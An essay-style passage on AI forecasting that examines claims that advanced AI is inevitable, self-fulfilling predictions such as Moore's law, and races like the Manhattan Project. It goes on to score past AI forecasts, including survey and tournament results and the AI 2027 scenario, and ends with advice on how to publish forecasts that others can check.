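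A modern version is that if advanced AI is coming, slowing down is futile, and if it isn't, slowing down is unnecessary. This fails for the same reason, since whether advanced AI comes may depend on whether people slow down. Barnett and colleagues have a better argument because they explain why the outcome would be the same without any particular developer, namely that a rival would take its place. That is a good reason to think one company's withdrawal would change little, but a much weaker reason to think the same if all the leading developers stopped together, because fewer capable rivals would be left.

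People can believe that an outcome is inevitable and still have reason to work toward it. Drago overlooks this when he accuses Mechanize of inconsistency. He says that people who truly believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to work for it, and notes that Marx called revolution a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet to encourage one. But a revolution could be inevitable because people like Marx would always write such pamphlets. Mechanize also believes it can make automation come sooner, which is reason enough to work on it.

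### Forecasts that help bring about what they predict

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling period to two years. His observation, known as Moore's law, then became a target. Sarma and colleagues describe how the American semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its shared plans, so that firms, investors and governments could coordinate their research and investment. By 1996 Moore was calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind its competitors if it did not keep up with the predicted pace.

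The trend is therefore a poor example of technology following its own course regardless of what people believe. But belief is not always enough to sustain progress. Processor clock speeds largely stopped rising in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot, even though the whole industry wanted speeds to keep rising.

A hypothetical example shows how reflexivity distorts a forecasting record. Suppose everyone expects a breakthrough in F years. If forecasts of an early breakthrough attract money, it might arrive after 4 + F/2 years. If such forecasts instead cause alarm and lead governments to restrict research, it might arrive after 12 − F/2 years.

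| Forecast (years) | Outcome if forecasts attract money | Outcome if forecasts cause restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 10 | 6 |

In both cases, only a forecast of eight years comes true exactly. When forecasts attract money, someone who predicts four years misses by only two, because the prediction brings the breakthrough forward. When forecasts lead to restrictions, the same prediction misses by six years, because it delays the breakthrough. Comparing forecasts with outcomes would therefore make the first forecaster look much better than the second, even if both understood the technology equally well.

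#### Races that begin with a belief

The belief that rivals are racing can also start a race. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might develop an atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion and employed over 100,000 people at its peak. Germany did have a nuclear program, but in 1942 its leaders concluded that they couldn't build a bomb in time for the war and kept the program small.

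In late 1944, Allied investigators found evidence that Germany had largely dropped out of the race to build an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed, and they tested the first bomb in July 1945. After the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin made a Soviet bomb an urgent priority, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. The race against Germany had helped to start one between the United States and the Soviet Union. Someone would probably have built the bomb eventually, but without the fear of Germany it might well have come after the war.

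A race can also fail to produce the technology. AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of large technology companies, describes how fears of Japanese dominance in AI helped persuade the Reagan administration to fund the Strategic Computing Initiative in the 1980s. The program spent a billion dollars and didn't achieve its goals. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had caused much of the fear, also fell well short of its ambitions. Confident forecasts and rivalry brought in funding, but researchers at the time didn't know how to build what the governments wanted.

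### Who benefits from claims of inevitability

The AI Now Institute argues that talk of inevitability serves AI companies. If artificial general intelligence always seems close, investors will keep paying for data centers, and if some company is bound to build it, governments have an excuse to do nothing. Dotson (2015) examines how people come to see certain technologies as unavoidable. It notes that other scholars had already recognized an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism, which gives voters little reason to debate something they think nobody can change.

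The Mechanize essay ends with a job advertisement, and Drago points out that the company also has to recruit in a field where talented engineers are scarce. Engineers with doubts about automating everyone's job may feel better about joining if they believe the automation will happen anyway.

These motives don't make the claim false, since people can benefit from promoting a true claim. To refute the determinists' argument, a critic has to show that one of its premises is wrong or that the conclusion doesn't follow.

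Motive affects how much weight to give someone's word. If a company would call its product inevitable whether or not it was, its statement isn't evidence either way. But readers can check the evidence about telephones and jet engines without trusting Mechanize.

Motive can still influence which evidence a writer includes, so readers should look for missing cases, such as the Mesoamerican roads without carts. This applies to critics too. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, a startup that develops AI for individual users, and the company would struggle to attract staff and investors who believed that tools for assisting workers had no future.

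## How past AI forecasts have fared

Outsiders can rarely be sure of a forecaster's motives, but they can compare old forecasts with what happened. The comparison is fair only if the scoring method rewards honest probabilities and whoever picks the forecasts does so before seeing how they turned out.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. On a yes-or-no question, the score is

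(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Some of the questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers from its models. OpenAI dropped one category, which leaves three to score:

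| Danger | Median forecast of a higher rating | Result | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60% | Raised | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 30% | Raised | 0.49 |
| Models acting autonomously | 65% | Raised | 0.12 |

The average score is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% every time. If OpenAI had left its rating for weapons unchanged, the average would have been 0.12, a good score, so whether the forecasters look skilled depends on a single decision at one company.

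If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who says p can expect a score of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The q(1 − q) term is due to chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The (p − q)² term is the penalty for giving a probability p that differs from the true probability q, so forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. The chance term is usually much larger. Suppose ten unrelated events each have an 80% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 80% for each while another says 60%. The better forecaster will score better only 68% of the time, tie 20% of the time, and score worse the other 12%. Comparing forecasters on AI developments in the same year takes even more questions, because one unusually good model can raise the results on all of them together.

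A low Brier score can also come from easy questions. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, cites a study in which experts predicted slow-moving features of world politics 25 years ahead and got a Brier score of 0.07. If change happened in 8% of those cases, anyone who said 8% every time would have scored 0.074 and been perfectly calibrated, with no idea which cases would change. A score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a simple baseline, such as "no change" or "the trend continues".

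Forecasts of rare events are especially hard to score. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% yearly chance of a catastrophe. A forecaster who says 0% each year will have a better record than one who says 2%, typically for decades. Even after 50 years with one catastrophe, their Brier scores would be nearly tied, at 0.0200 and 0.0196. A logarithmic score, which penalizes forecasters more the less probability they gave to what happened, would clearly favor the forecaster who said 2%, because the penalty for having said 0% is infinite.

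### Experts

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and the predictions current in 2012 looked much like those that had already failed. The collection probably leans towards early dates, since people who expect AI in two hundred years seldom write about it.

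Surveys reduce this problem by approaching researchers who have published at major conferences, whether or not they have ever made a prediction. The group AI Impacts has run several. Sarma and colleagues report that between the last two rounds, a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds, which gave researchers good reason to revise their forecasts, but those who had expected something like it would not have needed to revise them so much.

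The wording of a question affects forecasts about as much as news does. Sarma and colleagues estimate that it shifts them by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. Researchers give later dates when asked how likely the machines are to exist by a certain year than when asked for the year by which that likelihood reaches a certain level.

Nobody can check these distant dates yet, but the 2016 round also covered nearer milestones. The median researcher expected AI to translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2024, which was roughly right. The median forecast for writing high-school essays was 2026, but chatbots were writing passable ones by early 2023.

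### Panels and crowds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in areas such as AI and nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions about world events. By mid-2025, 38 questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the total number of questions as 172, so most remain unscored.

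Both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. The forecasts' Brier scores were 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

The 421 people in the 2025 survey did better. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The last column below shows the error of their median forecast as a percentage of the error from assuming no change, so anything under 100% beats that baseline.

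| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Error relative to "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 4% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 6% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 26% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 43% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 56% |
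| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 77% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 790% |

The starting values for FrontierMath, RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified include results from OpenAI's o3 model. Without o3, they were 2%, 0.60 and 55%. Some forecasters seem to have worked from the older SWE-bench figure of 55%, probably because the survey updated its reference numbers several weeks after it opened. Measured from that figure, the SWE-bench error would be 27% instead of 77%.

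The forecasters did well on most benchmarks, though "no change" is an easy baseline to beat when scores rise every year. Revenue is a fairer test because many of them extended a trend, usually by doubling or tripling the latest figure. The figure they used was out of date, but tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, would still have given only $19.2 billion. On public concern, they would have done much better by predicting no change.

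In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel, LEAP, to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. If Naam's figure of four hours is right, Claude Mythos Preview had already passed all three medians by May.

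In the experts' longer-term forecast, the median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. Growing from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so reaching it in mid-2030 would mean one doubling about every three years, compared with every seven months in METR's original data. The median answers to two questions can come from different people, so perhaps no one on the panel believed both, but anyone who did was predicting a drastic slowdown. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* acknowledged that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

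Panel forecasts can also mislead readers who misunderstand the question. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe how the institute revised a report after such an error. Panelists had predicted what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios as the closest to what happened, not how likely each scenario was. A panelist who gives rapid progress a 40% chance thinks it probably won't happen, and so might predict that only 5% of the panel will choose it.

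Forecasting sites such as Metaculus combine the predictions of anyone who wants to take part. Sarma and colleagues describe Metaculus's forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) as shortening from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025. The forecasts have since moved partly back, and in July 2026 the site's median date for the first AGI system was October 2032. Some delay is normal as time passes without AGI. If a crowd gives AGI the same chance of arriving every year, its expected wait stays the same, so its median date moves back by one year each year. This effect accounts for roughly half of the recent delay. The rest came from forecasters changing their minds, and it is too early to know whether the newer forecasts are more accurate.

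### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had to trade detail against probability. Adding detail gives people more specific claims to test but makes the whole story less likely to come true. For example, a story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has only an 11% chance of getting all ten right.

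Its authors never thought 2027 was more likely than not. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the dates by which Lifland and the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought there was an even chance of AGI:

| When they said it | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
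| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Several newspapers reported in early 2026 that the authors had pushed back their 2027 prediction. The newspapers had compared an old mode, the single most likely year, with a new median. When a forecast allows for very long delays, its median is later than its mode, so this mistake exaggerated the change. The authors soon moved their dates earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of an AI that companies would rather keep than their human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

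#### How its authors graded it

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project compared its AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, far below the predicted 85%.

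The 65% figure depends on how the authors averaged. Taking each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. The authors averaged within categories first because they thought compute was less informative than capability about the pace of progress. That reason is sensible, and the figure they published is less flattering than the mean or median of the separate predictions.

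In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from a change in method, because the new grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the large miss on SWE-bench. It also left out compute predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on pace, so not every omission made the scenario look more accurate. The project admitted it had been clearly wrong about China, which had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and about public attention to AI, which had grown much less than predicted, at least in the survey the project had chosen to measure it.

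These grades are good evidence that the authors understood the near future better than most people did. They are much weaker evidence for the scenario's boldest claim, that AI research will speed itself up enough to produce superintelligence within months. Someone who expected steady growth without that acceleration could have made similar predictions about revenue and compute in 2025. The authors also decided in August that their forecasts would apply only if development goes as fast as technically feasible. Since OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed training, the authors could now blame a wrong forecast on the delays unless they say how much delay would make the forecasts no longer apply.

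#### Checking the reasoning

In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model behind the scenario's dates. It examined the model's equations and code, because there were hardly any results yet to compare the model with.

The model gave roughly 40% of its weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time needed for all of them is

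4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whether it starts at 15 minutes or a billionth of a second. The result depended largely on the choice of 10%, yet the forecasters had included no uncertainty about it. Another accelerating curve, which titotal fitted to the same data about equally well, reached a horizon of only a few months by 2030.

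titotal also found that the model's written description included a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but that the code used the forecasters' own guesses instead. A graph that the authors had shared widely did not come from the model at all.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 reward for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph was misleading and withdrew one of their arguments for the accelerating curve. They still thought it reasonable to use judgment where no data exist, and said theirs was the least bad model available. A revised version had median dates of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman programmer, but still gave a 25% to 40% chance of one by the end of 2027. They were right that people sometimes have to act on poor estimates. But a guess looks more trustworthy when it comes out of a simulation, so readers needed a clear warning about which numbers were guesses.

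This case shows why a forecast's reasoning and its results need separate checks. By the February grading, METR's 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model that reached a superhuman programmer in March 2027. METR's original, much simpler exponential trend has turned out too slow for 2026. The flawed model has therefore done better so far, but its curve still reaches infinity for no good reason, so it is unreliable near that point. The audit also affected the score, since the same progress was only 0.66 times the predicted pace when measured against the mistaken graph.

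Scoring each part of a forecasting model separately can show where its reasoning went wrong. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra built an influential model that estimated when transformative AI would arrive, based on how much compute it might need. In a later review, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander found that she had been close on spending and the price of computation. But she had expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and he puts the actual rate at 200%. Over five years, algorithms would improve 3.7-fold at her rate, compared with 243-fold at his. She had relied mainly on one study of an easy image-recognition task, where researchers had already found most of the improvements.

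### Failures in both directions

People who expect fast AI progress and people who expect slow progress can both find embarrassing forecasts by the other side. Each forecast below gave at least an even chance to a reasonably clear outcome by a certain date, and either that date has passed or the opposite happened before it. The first three come from *2025 in AI predictions*.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Confidence | Result |
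|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any single human in 2025 | "Probably" | Mostly false |
| Aidan McLau | An OpenAI o-series model solves a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025 | 60% | False |
| Victor Taelin | His company has AGI, defined as proving theorems as well as he can, by the end of 2025 | Offered to bet up to $100,000 | False |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | No AI reaches gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 97.7% | False |
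| AI researchers, 2016 | No AI writes a good high-school essay before 2026 | 50% | False, about three years early |

The sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data is another failed prediction of slow progress, although they said it wasn't a rigorous forecast. Five or six cases are too few to tell which side fails more often. Two of the three failed predictions of fast progress were about general intelligence, whereas the failed predictions of slow progress were about particular skills. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks that models are becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful only at the rate skeptics predict. Revenue is the main evidence against his view, because it grew faster than even the optimists in the survey had expected.

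### Short-term skill and long-term questions

Forecasters improve by making predictions, seeing the results and adjusting. They can do this many times with questions about next month but almost never with questions about 2050. Sempere points out that some habits that help with short-term questions could hurt with long-term ones. For example, "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice about the next six months but may be bad advice about the next 20 years. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's early research, experts' accuracy on political and economic questions fell towards chance when they predicted about five years ahead.

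Good short-term forecasters also disagree about the long term. Sempere's group, Samotsvety, has an excellent record and expects AI to change the world dramatically, while the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were much more doubtful. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later, so a year of benchmark results couldn't show which group was right about the date. Forecasting skill may also not last from one year to the next. Cotra came third of the 421 but soon judged her own forecasts for 2026 much too low.

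The forecasts people remember are also a biased sample. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a blog post describing AI in each year up to 2026. Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* presents it as a remarkable success ("He got it all right"), then lists several misses. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so the older post served as a credential for the new one. If 100 people write such scenarios and each has a 2% chance of looking right by luck, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. Readers will hear about that one and forget the others. The best way to tell skill from luck is to see how the same person's next forecast does. *AI 2027* has so far done well enough to make luck a less likely explanation for the first success.

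### What a forecaster should publish

Outsiders often have to decide what would make a forecast false before they can check it. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027 but didn't specify what would count as failure. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposed calling the prediction false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously couldn't do any of several things, such as automating nearly all AI research. Anthropic also didn't make clear how likely it thought its prediction was.

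Skeptics also make vague forecasts. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) deserves credit for registering its claims in advance, but it predicts that "nothing particularly scary happens" by the end of 2027, and people already disagree about how scary the security incidents of 2026 were.

A forecaster who wants others to be able to check the result should publish:

- **The question**, with a deadline and a named source or judge, so that a stranger could settle it.
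- **A probability**, or a median and an 80% range if the answer is a date or quantity. A single year leaves readers to guess whether it is a mode or a median.
- **The conditions**, including how large a pause or fall in spending would cancel the forecast.
- **A simple baseline** for comparison, such as the recent trend.
- **The data and code**, with a note of which numbers are guesses and how far the answer moves when they change.
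- **The scoring method**, chosen before the results arrive. The choice of average alone moved the first grade for *AI 2027* between 65% and 84%.
- **Every earlier forecast and revision**, with dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland have done this, which is why anyone can see that their dates moved earlier for years, then later, then earlier again.
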